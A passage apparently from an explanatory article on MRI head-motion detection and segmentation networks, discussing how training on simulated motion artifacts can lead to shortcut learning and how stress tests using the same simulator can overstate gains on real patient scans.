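| Larger network, with contrast changes as well | 0.898 | 0.71 |

The version that did best on simulated motion was almost useless on real motion, and the one that did worst was the best on real scans. A developer who chose between them using simulated scans alone would have picked the wrong one. (Bricout, Ebrahimi Kahou and Bouix (2025), in *Estimating Head Motion in Structural MRI Using a Deep Neural Network*, an earlier preprint of the study, report the 0.94 and the 0.71 as results of "our model", but the final table shows that they belong to different versions.)

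Most of the improvement came with the flips, noise and blur. This fits the objection that the network detects traces of the simulation software, because noise and blur would hide fine traces. It also fits a simpler explanation: the network had become used to the noise and sharpness of its training scans and misread those of another scanner as motion. Adding simulated motion to the still scans in MR-ART could distinguish the two explanations. The network should do well on these scans if it relies on traces of the software, and badly if it misreads the scanner's noise and sharpness.

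Training can also make the signature less useful. Loizillon and colleagues labeled scans with simulated noise or poor contrast as motion-free, and these made up two thirds of the motion-free training examples. Their network therefore couldn't succeed just by detecting that TorchIO had altered a scan. It could still have used traces specific to the motion function, since neither noise nor contrast changes involve rotating the head. To remove that shortcut, a developer could rotate each copy of the head and then rotate it back before assembling k-space. The result would contain the uneven noise but hardly any motion artifact, and the network would have to learn to classify it as motion-free.

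The objection is less serious for segmentation, because detecting that software altered a scan doesn't help a network locate the femur. A segmentation network can still overfit to one kind of artifact. In Westfechtel and colleagues' training scans, the simulated artifacts were the same in every slice, so the network could have learned to discount patterns that repeat across slices. This would be less useful on real scans, where the artifacts changed between slices, and may be one reason the TorchIO artifacts added so little.

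A stress test can mislead for the same reason if the developer used the same simulator in training. In the ROOD-MRI experiments, training on all 11 transforms produced large gains, but the tests used those same transforms, so the results may overstate the gain on patients' scans. Anyone stress-testing a model should first find out which augmentations its developer used in training. If they included simulated motion, a second simulator that moves the head or orders the k-space lines differently would make a fairer test, and scans of people who really moved would be better still.
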